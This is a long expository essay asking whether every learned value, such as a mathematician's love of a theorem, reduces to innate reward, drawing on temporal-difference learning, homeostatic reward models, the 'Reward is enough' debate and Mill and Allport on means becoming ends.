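# Does all learned value reduce to a fixed reward? Abstract knowledge as a means and as an end

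## Reward, value, means and ends

People come to value many things that have no obvious connection to food, warmth or safety. A mathematician may give up income and free time to spend years on a theorem for which she expects no use. One account explains the theorem's value to her through a small set of innate rewards. Proofs have brought her praise, a salary and moments of pleasure, and the theorem matters because it is likely to bring more of them. A rival account holds that she has come to care about something new, which no rule present at her birth could have covered. Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have all worked on parts of this question. They share a vocabulary, most of it from *reinforcement learning* (the branch of machine learning that deals with systems that learn from rewards and penalties), but they don't always mean the same things by it.

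### Reward signals and learned values

An *agent* is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions. Each situation the agent can tell apart from the others is a *state*, and the set of all its states is its *state space*. At every step the agent receives a single number, the *reward signal*, and learns from it. The *reward function* is the rule that determines the number for each situation. For a chess program, it could simply be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else.

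In everyday speech a reward is a thing, such as a meal or a medal. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an animal's reward signal is instead the output of neurons in its brain. They divide the agent's environment into an external part and an internal part, and they place the source of every reward signal in the internal part, inside the animal. So the mathematician's reward signal comes from a process in her head that responds to what she believes she has proved, rather than from the theorem itself. The dispute is about whether that response follows an innate list, whether reaching any goal she has adopted is enough to trigger it, or whether it is only evidence of what is valuable.

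Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them. Most reinforcement-learning systems therefore also learn a *value function*, an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a state:

$$V(s)=E\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\cdots\right]$$

Here $E$ is the average over what might happen, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A state that gives no reward itself can still have high value if it leads to states that do.

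The agent has to estimate $V$ from experience, and the best-known method is *temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s, as Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) recount in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it computes an error,

$$\delta = r+\gamma V(s')-V(s),$$

and then shifts its old estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of that error, the learning rate: $V(s)\leftarrow V(s)+\alpha\delta$.

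Let $s$ be the state "last lemma proved" and $s'$ the state "theorem finished", where the project ends and no further reward follows. Both start with a value of 0. Finishing brings a reward of 1, and the learning rate is 0.5. Then $\delta = 1+0-0 = 1$, and the value of having the last lemma rises from 0 to 0.5. After a second project of the same kind the error is only 0.5 and the value goes to 0.75; after a third it is 0.875. The error shrinks towards zero as the reward becomes expected. (Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in roughly this pattern, according to Dudhabhate and Costa, with exceptions that neuroscientists are still arguing over.)

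The state before the lemma, "promising idea", also starts with a value of 0. On the second project the mathematician moves from the idea to the lemma and receives no reward on that step. But the lemma is now worth 0.5, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ the error is $0+0.9\times 0.5-0 = 0.45$, and the idea acquires a value of 0.225. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes the same process for an animal that must perform a long sequence of actions before it gets any food. Value moves back one state per round until even the first correct action leads to a state that has value.

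This example is idealised, since nobody proves the same research theorem three times. The arithmetic works only if the mathematician's brain treats different projects as visits to the same state, and much will depend on how it groups projects into states.

### Primary and conditioned reinforcers

Psychologists had described much of this before anyone wrote the equations. A *primary reinforcer* is a stimulus that triggers reward innately. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* gives the examples of a sweet taste, which is rewarding the first time an animal meets it, and pain, which an animal will escape without being taught. Genes probably specify such stimuli. A *conditioned* (or *secondary*) *reinforcer* becomes rewarding through association with other rewards, as the sight of a food does when it regularly precedes the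 flavour.

Rigoli (2025) describes the standard demonstration in *On the origin of the reward function*. The experimenter repeatedly shows rats a visual cue and then gives them food. Later the rats get a lever that produces the cue but no food, and they press it again and again.

In temporal-difference terms, the cue has a learned value, so its appearance produces a positive error even when $r$ is 0, as the lemma did above. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a 2026 paper on teaching methods for autistic learners, applies this to praise and tokens. According to the paper, a response and the first reliable signal of value must occur within about 0.3 to 2 seconds of each other for the synapses involved to change. Food or pay can come much later if something with learned value comes in between. For someone years away from proving a theorem, a colleague's nod or a lemma that checks out could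 be that earlier signal.

### Means and ends as different types

The value of a conditioned reinforcer looks like the value of a means. But English is loose here, because people use "want" for means and ends alike: a man wants to save his sister's life, and he wants to give her penicillin. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* separates the two wants with a small decision system. It has a list of outcomes (the sister lives, the sister dies) and a list of actions (give penicillin, don't). A utility function attaches a number to each outcome, here 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. A conditional probability function gives the chance of each outcome after each action: with penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, without it 0.3. The expected utility of an action $a$ is then

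$$EU(a)=\sum_{o}U(o)\,P(o\mid a),$$

which comes to 0.9 for giving penicillin and 0.3 for withholding it, and the system picks the larger.

*Terminal values* are part of the utility function. *Instrumental values* do not appear in this version, since actions lead directly to outcomes. They appear once the system represents chains of causes. If B reliably leads to C, a planner that wants C can save effort by first looking for a way to B. The value of B then depends entirely on beliefs. If the brother became convinced that penicillin causes pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from his sister, although his utility function would not have changed. Valuing B is also only a shortcut, and a sensible planner drops it when B would not lead to C. For example, a driver who wants the car door open so that he can get in will not tear it off with a steam shovel.

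Suppose the mathematician learns that her lemma cannot help with the theorem. If she valued the lemma purely as a means, she should lose interest in it as soon as she understands this. If some interest survives, either the lemma had become an end for her or her estimate of its value is out of date, and these two explanations are hard to tell apart.

Rigoli makes the same distinction in the language of reinforcement learning. A decision combines beliefs about what each action leads to (a fridge probably has chocolate in it) with a reward function (chocolate gets 10, the fridge gets 0). Anything with a nonzero reward is an end, and anything with zero reward can at most be a means.

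Yudkowsky uses his formalism to argue that a familiar argument for selfishness makes a type error. A philosopher claims that a mother who helps her son really wants the happiness of believing that he is well. Asked about a mother who dies pushing her son out of the way of a truck, the philosopher replies that she did it because of the feeling of importance she attached to the decision. The original claim was about utility, which belongs to outcomes, but the reply is about expected utility, which belongs to actions. Every chooser in the formalism takes the action with the highest expected utility, so we can't infer from that which outcomes the chooser ranks highly.

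People make the same mistake about someone who proves theorems when they say "she must be getting something out of it, or she wouldn't do it." Something in her head does cause her choice, but her goal could still be either the proof or a feeling. I don't think this settles much, because it removes only one bad argument for the view that all value reduces to innate reward. The better arguments rest on how learning works.

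Yudkowsky concedes that human minds do not keep the types apart as the formalism does. He thinks people mostly have a jumble of things with conditional value and have to work out afterwards which ones get that value from something else. A temporal-difference learner does not keep the types apart either, because it stores the lemma's learned value of 0.5 as a number with no record of the reward it came from.

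The *reward hypothesis* is the conjecture that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward function that depends only on the agent's latest experience can capture a set of preferences if and only if those preferences obey five axioms, four of them the classic ones of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. One axiom requires that the agent be able to compare any two outcomes, so no such function can represent the mathematician's preferences if she regards her theorem and her daughter's happiness as incomparable.

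*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) treats goals in two settings, as the agent's own desires and as the desires of the agent's designer. Only the first applies to the mathematician, since nobody designed her. Even if her preferences obeyed all five axioms, this would show only that some reward function describes them. That function might reward proving the theorem as an end in itself, which is not what people mean when they trace her work back to innate reward.

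### Intrinsic value and intrinsic reward

The word "intrinsic" causes confusion in this area because it is used in two ways. A thing has *intrinsic value* for an agent, in the sense used here, if the agent values it for its own sake. *Intrinsic reward* is an engineering term for a reward that the agent computes internally, for novelty for instance, in addition to the reward from its task.

The engineers took the idea from psychology. Singh and colleagues trace the term "intrinsically motivated" to a 1950 paper by Harlow, whose rhesus monkeys worked for hours on mechanical puzzles with no outside reward. Singh and colleagues class intrinsic rewards as primary, meaning hard-wired from the start of the agent's life, on the grounds that exploration and play helped ancestors to reproduce. They reject the view that such motivation is a conditioned reinforcer, something the monkeys had learned to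 associate with food.

Schmidhuber's *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (2007) describes an agent that receives an external reward, such as a negative one for bumping into a wall, and also a curiosity reward whenever its internal model of the world gets better at compressing its past observations. If the mathematician had that curiosity reward, a new theorem might bring her a lot of it while she was working the theorem out. Once she had absorbed the theorem, her model would stop improving and the reward would stop. The reward is intrinsic, but the theorem is a means to it, useful only while it improves her model, whereas someone who values the theorem for its own sake would still be glad of it thirty years later.

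### Four questions and two claims

"What makes the theorem valuable to her?" can mean four different questions. The first is where the value came from. Perhaps a teacher praised her at eleven for a neat argument. The second is what sustains it now. If praise, pay and pleasure all stopped for good, she might lose interest within a year, or she might not. The third is what she aims at. For example, would she take a pill that left her happy but falsely convinced that she had the proof? The fourth is whether the theorem is worth valuing at all. That question belongs to ethics, so the discussion below covers only origin, upkeep and aim.

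Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A love of proofs that began with a teacher's praise may have needed no praise for decades. The mathematician may also aim at the proof itself and refuse the pill, yet have an interest that would fade without reward signals she never thinks about.

The *reduction thesis* holds that every learned value is instrumental to *core reward*, an innate and fixed set of things such as food, warmth, pleasure and the absence of pain. Including curiosity in the set, as Singh and colleagues would, makes the thesis easier to defend but also less surprising.

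The opposing claim is that an agent able to reason about new sources of value cannot have a *static* reward function, one that stays the same throughout the agent's life. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) proposes one way such an agent might judge something new. The agent values a key, or a new way of representing the world, by how much it widens what the agent can do, without a separate reward for keys.

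Whether a reward function counts as static depends on what it takes as input. Chocolate is worth more to a hungry person than to a full one, which looks like a change in the function. *Reward Bases* models reward as a weighted sum,

$$r(x)=\sum_i m_i\,r_i(x),$$

where each $r_i$ is one kind of reward, such as food or water, and the weight $m_i$ follows the body's current need for it. If chocolate scores 1 on the food component, it yields a reward of 1 when the weight is 1 and of 0.1 when the weight has dropped to 0.1. Count hunger as an input and the rule has stayed exactly the same. Leave hunger out and the rule changes several times a day. Anyone who says that reward must or cannot be static owes an account of the inputs.

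The reduction thesis and the claim against static reward could both be true or both be false, though they usually appear as rivals. It is also possible for only one of them to be true. Both would be false if the mathematician's reward function never changed but her attachment to the theorem no longer depended on it, so that she kept pursuing the theorem even when it could bring her no core reward. For both to be true, reasoning about new things could force her brain to add entries to its reward function, such as "theorems", with each entry standing in for expected core reward and lapsing when that reward failed to come.

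## The case for reducing learned value to innate reward

The argument for the reduction thesis has three premises:

1. The genome fixes the reward function.
2. People learn every other evaluation, and what they learn is a prediction of that reward.
3. Whatever someone values as a predictor of reward, she values as a means to it.

Genes do not specify that theorems are valuable, so a mathematician must have learned to value her theorem. She learned to value it as a predictor of something innately rewarding, and so she values it as a means. This reasoning is valid, but the conclusion requires more than the weak versions of the premises, which hardly anyone disputes.

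### What the core contains

In *Motivation Explained*, Rolls (2016) argues that animals' genes mostly specify goals and leave the actions to learning. Genes could in principle specify behaviour directly, as they do when a plant grows towards light. As a test, he suggests asking whether a rat can learn either to raise or to lower its tail for the same food. If it can, the food is a goal, because no fixed link connects it to a movement. A genome that works this way needs to specify only a limited list of goals, and the animal can learn new ways to reach them in places its ancestors never saw.

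Primary reinforcers include more than food, warmth and the absence of pain. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, puts their number at perhaps 100, each specified by different genes. The table in his 2016 chapter includes a smile, play, reputation in a group, control over one's own actions and a parent's love for a child. It also includes "solving an intellectual problem", and Rolls comments that practice at this might be adaptive.

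If solving problems belongs on the list of innate rewards, the first premise survives but the conclusion is much less troubling. That reward explains the mathematician's persistence without a salary. Her theorem would still be a means, but only to the solving, and another equally hard problem would do as well. A defender who can add to the list freely can also rescue the thesis from any counterexample. One limit is that genes have to build a detector for each entry. Receptors on the tongue can detect sugar, but it is much less obvious what could detect a proof, unless the detector responds to something general, such as a drop in confusion.

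### Reward as the repair of a deficit

A stricter account of the core defines reward by what an outcome does to the body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from variables that the body keeps within narrow limits, such as glucose and temperature. Each variable has a *set point*, its ideal level. The *drive* $D$ is the distance of the body's current state $H$ from the set points, and the reward from an outcome that changes the state by $K$ is the resulting fall in drive:

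$$r(H,K)=D(H)-D(H+K)$$

Suppose a bodily variable has a set point of 10, a meal raises it by 3, and the reward is the reduction in distance from the set point. If the animal starts at level 4, the meal brings it to 7. The distance falls from 6 to 3, so the reward is $6-3=+3$. If it starts at 9, the same meal takes it to 12. The distance rises from 1 to 2, so the reward is −1. This reward function is static when the state of the body is one of its inputs.

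Plain distance is too simple in one respect, because it makes the meal worth +3 to a starving animal at level 1 as well. Keramati and Gutkin therefore use a more general form,

$$D(H)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^{n}\Big)^{1/m},$$

where $h_i$ is the level of variable $i$, $h_i^*$ is its set point, and $n>m>1$. With $n=4$ and $m=2$, for example, the drive for a single variable is the square of the shortfall. The meal is then worth $81-36=45$ at level 1 and $36-9=27$ at level 4. Suppose the animal at level 4 is also 6 short of water. The value of the meal drops to about 14, since most of the drive now comes from thirst. Experiments support this effect of one need on another: hunger inhibits sexual behaviour, and a lack of calcium reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

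Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward keeps its body as stable as it can. Write $D_0, D_1, D_2,\ldots$ for the drive at successive steps of a path that ends at the set point. The discounted sum of rewards is

$$(D_0-D_1)+\gamma(D_1-D_2)+\cdots = D_0-(1-\gamma)(D_1+\gamma D_2+\cdots).$$

The starting drive $D_0$ is given, so whatever maximizes the left side also minimizes the discounted sum of deviations. The proof requires $\gamma<1$. Without discounting, the sum of rewards depends only on where the path starts and ends, so getting dangerously cold today would not reduce an animal's total reward if it warmed up next week.

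A physiological definition of reward helps the reduction thesis avoid circularity. Without one, it is easy to say that animals seek reward and then define reward as whatever animals seek. With one, a laboratory can measure glucose without watching what the animal chooses. The definition also makes it possible to prove the theory wrong. Animals keep eating very palatable food after they have met their needs, and Keramati and Gutkin account for this by adding a term $T$ to the reward. With $T=2$, the meal at level 9 is worth $-1+2=+1$, and the animal eats past its set point. The extra term is reasonable for fat and sugar, but if every attachment may have its own $T$, the theory becomes circular again.

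Theorems have no set point, and Keramati and Gutkin limit their theory to rewards that have a regulatory system behind them. They leave social and novelty-induced rewards as a challenge for later work, so the theory doesn't yet cover praise from colleagues or the pull of an unsolved problem. They remark that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach, which is roughly true, but their formula explains this only if chess reduces some other bodily deficit. For a mathematician, the theory therefore covers the last step, her need to eat, and relies on learning to explain everything else.

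### Digestion and feeling

Even the taste of food may be a learned predictor of reward. Weber, Yee and colleagues (2025), in *The interoceptive origin of reinforcement learning*, argue that the signal that sustains reinforcement for food arises inside the body during digestion, below the level of awareness. On their account, primary reward is an evaluation of how an action affected vital processes, not the pleasure in the mouth. *In defense of pleasure* (Sung and Small, 2025) describes how an animal comes to prefer a flavour that regularly precedes usable energy and to avoid one that is followed by illness.

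An older experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss seems to support the opposite conclusion. Thirsty animals learned to peck a green key for water. The experimenter then disabled the green key and introduced a yellow one, which delivered water to the mouth in one group and directly into the stomach in the other. Only the animals that could taste the water learned to peck the yellow key. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that the brain estimates the benefit of food and water from their taste and computes reward from that estimate. They allow that the estimate could come from evolution or from earlier learning. If it comes from learning, the two accounts are compatible, because taste provides a signal quickly enough to reinforce a peck and digestion keeps that signal accurate over time. The experiment doesn't show that digestion alone can reinforce an action, or that taste would continue to do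 so if nothing ever followed it.

If the innate core works below awareness, it weakens a mathematician's objection that she never thinks about food when she works on number theory. She wouldn't be aware of the signals from her gut either, so her report shows little about what trained her. But those who defend an unconscious core can then no longer say that the mathematician does mathematics for pleasure.

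In a talk summarised by Hadi (2026) in *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis (Amitai Shenhav)*, Amitai Shenhav of UC Berkeley claimed that a single quantity, anticipated affect, drives all motivated behaviour. *Affect* is the good or bad feeling, usually mild, that comes with every perception. In his account, people represent a few possible futures and how each would feel, then act to move towards the better-feeling ones without first selecting a goal. An apparent goal is a pattern in behaviour that follows these gradients of anticipated affect.

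Shenhav also described a study in which one of his students asked people to list their goals for the coming day and rate the outcomes of reaching each goal and of failing to. How bad people expected to feel about not doing something was an even better predictor of what they pursued than how good they expected to feel about doing it. By this account, the mathematician might carry on mainly to avoid feeling bad about giving up.

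At the same talk, Rosa Cao asked whether a reinforcement-learning researcher could just say that the goal is to maximise affect. Shenhav agreed that this was right in one sense, but said the main difference was that his scheme compares a few outcomes at hand and needs no precomputed table of values. For the reduction thesis, it matters more that the sources of affect may not be fixed, even if every motive passes through affect. Someone could have learned to feel good about proofs without any innate reward now supporting the feeling.

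"How an outcome would feel" is also ambiguous, because it can mean how the outcome would feel once it happened or how the thought of it feels now. The difference matters for the pill that would leave her happily convinced of a proof she doesn't have. An agent that ranks futures by how they will feel should take the pill, since the future after it would feel wonderful, but an agent that follows its present reaction should refuse, since the thought of being deceived feels awful now. Shenhav's example of an *affective cliff*, the jolt of horror at the idea of walking out of a talk mid-sentence, fits either reading. Pleasure is her aim only on the first reading, because on the second the feeling motivates her to aim at a real proof.

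### From the theorem back to the meal

The core is only useful to the argument if value can travel from it to things as remote as a theorem. Temporal-difference learning provides the route. Suppose that a theorem leads to a published paper, the paper to a salary and the salary to food, and that only the last step brings any reward, of size 1. With $\gamma=0.9$ and enough repetitions, the values settle at

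$$V(\text{salary})=1,\qquad V(\text{paper})=0.9\times 1=0.9,\qquad V(\text{theorem})=0.9\times 0.9=0.81.$$

If digestion is the true reward and a meal only predicts it, the chain has one more link and the theorem's value is 0.729. Older drive-reduction theories had no mechanism for passing value along such a chain. Keramati and Gutkin consider it an advantage of their theory that money, which relieves no hunger by itself, can gain value this way.

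Evidence from rats suggests that the brain may also track which reward a learned value came from. *Reward Bases* describes experiments in which rats learned that one lever went with sweet juice and another with extremely unpleasant salt water. The experimenters then put the rats into a state that mimics salt deprivation, which the rats had never experienced. The rats immediately went to the salt lever. An ordinary temporal-difference learner would have kept avoiding that lever until it tasted the salt again and found it good. The proposed explanation is that the animal learns a separate value for each kind of reward and weights these values, like the rewards themselves, by its current needs.

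This supports the reduction thesis, because a learned value then keeps some record of its origin. It also predicts that if the theorem's value comes from food and praise, that value should shift when she is hungry or lonely, unless a salary serves so many needs that the shifts cancel out. The evidence from neurons is slight so far. The model was tested on 19 dopamine neurons from one monkey, some of which responded more to signs of food and others more to signs of juice.

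### Can a critic value an abstraction?

In that monkey experiment, the reward arrived 1.5 seconds after the picture that predicted it. Proving a theorem may take ten years, and no fixed sight or sound marks the proof. The second premise holds only if learned prediction also covers such cases.

Many reinforcement-learning systems have two parts, an *actor* that selects actions and a *critic* that learns the value function and trains the actor with its errors. On the boldest version of the reduction thesis, human values are the outputs of a critic in the brain. This critic can attach a value to any concept the person has learned. When someone says she values freedom, for example, the concept of freedom triggers a prediction of reward. Subgoals get their value in the same way, which would explain why people rarely trace a plan all the way to an innate reward such as a meal or a hug. A chess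 player looks a few moves ahead and judges the position she would reach, and a mathematician can likewise judge that a lemma looks promising and stop there.

Daydreaming is an obvious difficulty. If the concept of a finished proof is enough to produce a positive signal, she could get that signal just by imagining the proof. The temporal-difference error makes this less rewarding than it seems. Suppose an ordinary afternoon has a value of 0 and the imagined proof starts with the same value as the real one, 0.81. When she starts to imagine it, the error is $0.9\times 0.81-0=+0.729$. When she stops and nothing has changed, the error is $0-0.81=-0.81$, so the daydream produces a small net negative error of $-0.081$. With a learning rate of 0.5, the imagined proof's value falls to 0.405 after one round and to about 0.2 after two.

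This works only if the critic can distinguish imagining a proof from having one. If it treats both as the same state, each unrewarded daydream about a proof lowers the value of real ones. A sceptic can fairly object that learning to value abstractions and distinguishing reality from imagination are separate problems, and that solving one needn't help with the other. The defender's best answer is that the brain has plenty of cues, because imagined scenes are fainter than perceived ones and don't lead to any action. Bodily needs also enforce the distinction eventually, since someone who spends the afternoon imagining roast meat will still be hungry by evening, and the critic will have to revise its estimates.

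Social reward is harder to correct. A small school of mathematicians can feel real admiration for one another's work for decades, even if the work has lost touch with everything else, and nothing corrects them until they run out of money or students. The second premise can still hold, since admiration may well be in the core, but learned values can drift far from survival without any prediction error.

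Heroin is the opposite case. It would excite the reward system of nearly anyone who took it, yet most people who have never tried it don't want it, because of what they have learned about addiction. So a complete description of someone's innate reward circuits would not tell you what she values; you would also need to know her history. Defenders of the reduction thesis can accept this and reply that she predicts misery after the high, which is still a prediction about core reward. But the reduction then depends on everything she has come to believe, and a list of innate rewards explains rather little by itself.

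### What the brainstem knows about mathematics

The innate parts of the reward system lie largely in evolutionarily old structures such as the hypothalamus and the brainstem. These structures receive excellent information about water on a thirsty person's tongue, but almost none about a maths problem she is working through in her head. Their wiring cannot distinguish a correct lemma from a subtly wrong one.

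A simple model combines two signals, an innate one $u$ and a learned guess $V$, into the value that actually guides her:

$$v = w\,u+(1-w)\,V$$

The weight $w$ is close to 1 when the innate circuits have good information and close to 0 when they don't. With the water, the innate signal overrides and corrects the learned guess, while with the maths problem the brain has to rely on that guess. For intermediate values of $w$, the innate signal and the guess can disagree. Checking forty tedious cases may feel bad ($u=-1$) while the learned guess is favourable ($V=2$). With $w=0.25$ the total is $-0.25+1.5=1.25$, which is positive, so she keeps checking even though she doesn't enjoy it.

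At first this seems to support the second premise. The genome could not have encoded the value of a lemma in number theory in advance, so that value must come from a learned predictor, which innate signals trained on occasions when they were informative.

But while the innate signal is absent, the predictor can correct each guess only against the next one. If there is no reward and no discounting from thought to thought, learning moves the value of each thought towards the value of the next and stops when they are equal. This can happen with every thought in the sequence worth 0, 0.81 or 50. The innate rewards determine the values only where the chain of thoughts reaches them, such as when a talk goes well or a paper is rejected. With discounting, a closed loop of thoughts must satisfy $V=0.9V$, which is true only when $V=0$, so a mathematician cut off from all innate reward would slowly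 lose interest.

The reliance on learned guesses thus supports the second premise as an account of her history, since core reward trained the predictor. But it weakens the premise as a description of her present state, since for long stretches nothing makes the predictor's output track core reward. Rolls, whose list of primary reinforcers supports the first premise, also does not fully accept the second. He holds that reasoning can provide goals that differ from those of the emotional systems.

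Innate circuits can also take learned signals as inputs, so they may respond to things their wiring alone could not detect. A circuit that rewards admiration could respond to a mathematician's learned prediction that colleagues will admire her proof, even while she is alone. The reward function's wiring would still be innate, but what it rewards would change as she learns.

### "Reward is enough"

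David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton gave the idea its most general form in "Reward is enough" (2021). They proposed that intelligence and its abilities, including knowledge, perception, language and social skill, can be understood "as subserving the maximisation of reward" by an agent in its environment. On this view, the mathematician understands number theory because such knowledge helps an agent get reward.

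The hypothesis doesn't specify the reward. A squirrel's might be survival time or the absence of pain, and a kitchen robot's might be its user's healthy eating. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* distinguishes this hypothesis, which concerns abilities, from the older reward hypothesis, which concerns goals. The difference matters because an agent could acquire all its abilities by pursuing reward and later use them for something else. Both hypotheses also allow a reward function that gives reward for theorems directly. So "Reward is enough" makes it more credible that reward can produce abstract knowledge, but it doesn't support the premise that the reward is innate and fixed.

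*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) makes the best-developed criticism of this view, which is that one number cannot represent all the drives an animal has to balance. Silver and his co-authors had said that a single reward signal can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but weighted sums miss some reasonable compromises. Suppose a mathematician scores a year of pure research 10 for mathematics and 0 for family, a year at home 0 and 10, and a mixed year 4 and 4. With any weights that add up to 1, the mixed year gets 4 and at least one of the extreme years gets 5 or more. She would therefore never choose the mixed year, though plenty of people would.

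A single number given at the end of the year could still produce that choice if it depended on the worse of the two totals. The criticism is stronger for priorities that allow no trade-offs, as when someone will not give up any of her child's safety for any number of theorems. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no scalar can represent such an ordering.

None of this weakens the reduction thesis much, because the thesis posits a set of core rewards and can keep them separate. Vamplew and colleagues treat hunger, thirst and social bonding as innate objectives, and they agree with Silver and his co-authors that a scalar reward suffices for an agent to acquire knowledge. *Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further and rejects reward maximisation as a framework for studying intelligence. It draws in part on Sen's critique of the assumption that a rational person pursues her own interest in every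 act, which is closer to the mathematician's complaint.

### The objection from science and love

The reduction thesis implies that science and love are mere means, and that a mathematician cares about her theorem much as she cares about her bank card. Many people feel that this demeans them, but their discomfort is not evidence against the thesis. A better version of the objection rests on the fact that means are replaceable. In the chain above, the theorem is worth 0.81, and a job that leads straight to a salary is worth 0.9. Someone who valued the theorem only for what it leads to should take the job and feel no loss.

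Defenders will add further rewards, such as admiration and the pleasure of solving problems, until the theorem offers the greater reward. Love is easier for them to explain at first, because Rolls's list already includes parental attachment, so a parent's love is part of the core and not a means to something else. But a parent would not exchange her daughter for another child who promised slightly more of the same reward. An innate reward for attachment explains why she became attached, but not why she is attached to this particular child.

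The objection is to the third premise, the step from "she values it as a predictor" to "she values it as a means", not to the claims about the genome or the learning mechanism. That step looks doubtful when applied to innate rewards themselves. Natural selection shaped the taste for sugar because sugar helped our ancestors reproduce, but people don't eat cake as a means to reproduction. Vamplew and colleagues make the underlying point that organisms in general need not represent reproduction as a goal, because it emerges from their other objectives. Similarly, even if food and praise shaped how she values mathematics, she doesn't necessarily value it as a means to them.

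The defender can answer that a taste for sugar does not fade within a lifetime when it fails to produce children, whereas a learned prediction does fade, or at least should, when the reward stops coming. Suppose the salary no longer buys any food. With a learning rate of 0.5, the salary's value drops on the first round, the paper's on the second and the theorem's on the third, and all three then fall towards zero. If the mathematician's interest in the theorem falls with them, it is fair to call the theorem a means for her. If her interest stays the same, the third premise is false of her, however she first came to care about the theorem.

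## When a learned means becomes an end

Suppose a woman took up chess as a child because her grandfather let her stay up late to play. Thirty years later, she no longer plays in order to stay up late. The late bedtimes caused her interest in chess, but they are not its *content*, meaning what she now aims at. To infer from how a mathematician learned to value her theorem that she now values it as a means, as in the reduction argument, is to confuse cause with content.

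### Butler, Mill and Allport

*Psychological hedonism* is the view that people only ever pursue their own pleasure. Joseph Butler, an English clergyman, made the classic objection to it in sermons he published in 1726. Hunger is a desire for food, he argued, and eating is pleasant because the eater wanted food. In the same way, finishing a proof in number theory pleases the mathematician because she wanted the proof. Someone with no interest in the subject could finish the same proof and feel only relief. If the pleasure depends on an earlier desire, that desire was for something other than the pleasure.

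Pleasure sometimes comes before desire. A sweet taste pleases a newborn who has never wanted sugar, and a child may enjoy her first puzzle before she has any wish to solve puzzles. Some people also take up running purely for the mood it puts them in. So Butler has shown only that we can't infer that people pursue pleasure from the fact that they are pleased when they get what they want.

John Stuart Mill was a hedonist but accepted that means can become ends. In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he observes that coins are no more desirable in themselves than shiny pebbles. People first want money for the things it buys, then come to desire it for itself, sometimes very intensely, because they associate it with those things. Virtue can become an end in the same way, and people who love it then desire it as "a part of their happiness".

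In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore accuses Mill of a glaring contradiction here, since Mill had argued that pleasure is the only desirable thing because people desire nothing else. If happiness means pleasure, coins can't be part of it. If it means whatever a person desires for itself, coins can be part of it, but then "people desire only happiness" excludes nothing. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) describes a reading on which happiness is still the only thing people desire for itself, but this reading doesn't take Mill's remarks about virtue entirely literally.

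Defenders of the reduction thesis have the same choice. They can say that the mathematician only seems to value theorems for their own sake, or they can add theorems to her core reward once she has come to love them. If they add theorems, the core is no longer innate and fixed.

The psychologist Gordon Allport made Mill's observation into a general account of adult motives. *The Functional Autonomy of Motives* (Allport, 1937) argues that a motive can grow out of an earlier one and then continue without it. A former sailor longs for the sea although he no longer has to earn his living there. A craftsman, much like the mathematician, can't bring himself to do sloppy work, even when neither his income nor anyone's praise depends on the quality. But perhaps careful work still spares him shame, in which case one reward has only replaced another. Examples like these can't settle the matter unless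 someone removes the rewards.

### Cutting the link

That suggests a test in which we identify the innate reward that led an agent to value something, cut the connection between the two, make sure the agent knows about the cut, and see whether it still values the thing.

An agent's persistence shows that a learned means has become an end only if the agent knows that the means no longer leads to anything else it values. In a 1992 experiment that Rigoli describes, hungry rats learned to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then fed one group until they were full. When the lever no longer delivered food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones. They had only eaten this food when hungry, and had not yet learned that it was worth less to them when they were full. When pressing produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials.

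A plain value function, of the kind that temporal-difference learning produces, makes a definite prediction about this test. Telling it that the reward has gone changes nothing. It has to go through the experience, and each unrewarded trial removes a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining value:

$$V_n=(1-\alpha)^n\,V_0$$

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a starting value of 1, the learned value falls to 0.9 after one trial without reward, 0.35 after ten and about 0.12 after twenty. A planner that valued the thing purely as a means would stop valuing it as soon as it learned that the thing no longer led to reward. An end that no longer depended on the reward would keep its value throughout.

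| How the agent values the thing | Value just after it learns of the cut | Value after 20 unrewarded trials |
|---|---|---|
| As a means in a plan | 0 | 0 |
| As a stored prediction of reward | 1 | 0.12 |
| As an independent end | 1 | 1 |

So continued interest straight after the cut rules out only the planner. We can distinguish an independent end from an out-of-date prediction only by waiting to see whether the interest lasts.

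How long to wait depends on what counts as a trial. If each major theorem is a trial, a mathematician who finishes one every two years would need forty years for twenty trials, and after ten unrewarded years her theorems would still be worth 0.59 to her. If every working day counts, the value would be nearly gone within a month. So someone who keeps proving theorems for a decade after retirement, unpaid and unread, hasn't necessarily refuted the reduction thesis. It's also hard to remove every source of reward at once. If the pleasure of solving a problem is innate, proving theorems still rewards her after she retires.

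### Rats that work for a light

Rigoli defines an end as any outcome to which the reward function assigns a nonzero number, so the same thing can be both an end and a means. In his example, a person may run both because she enjoys it and because it keeps her healthy. He avoids calling ends "goals" because a goal may not be an end. If an experimenter tells someone to read words aloud, reading them is that person's goal, but she may do it only to look capable or avoid boredom.

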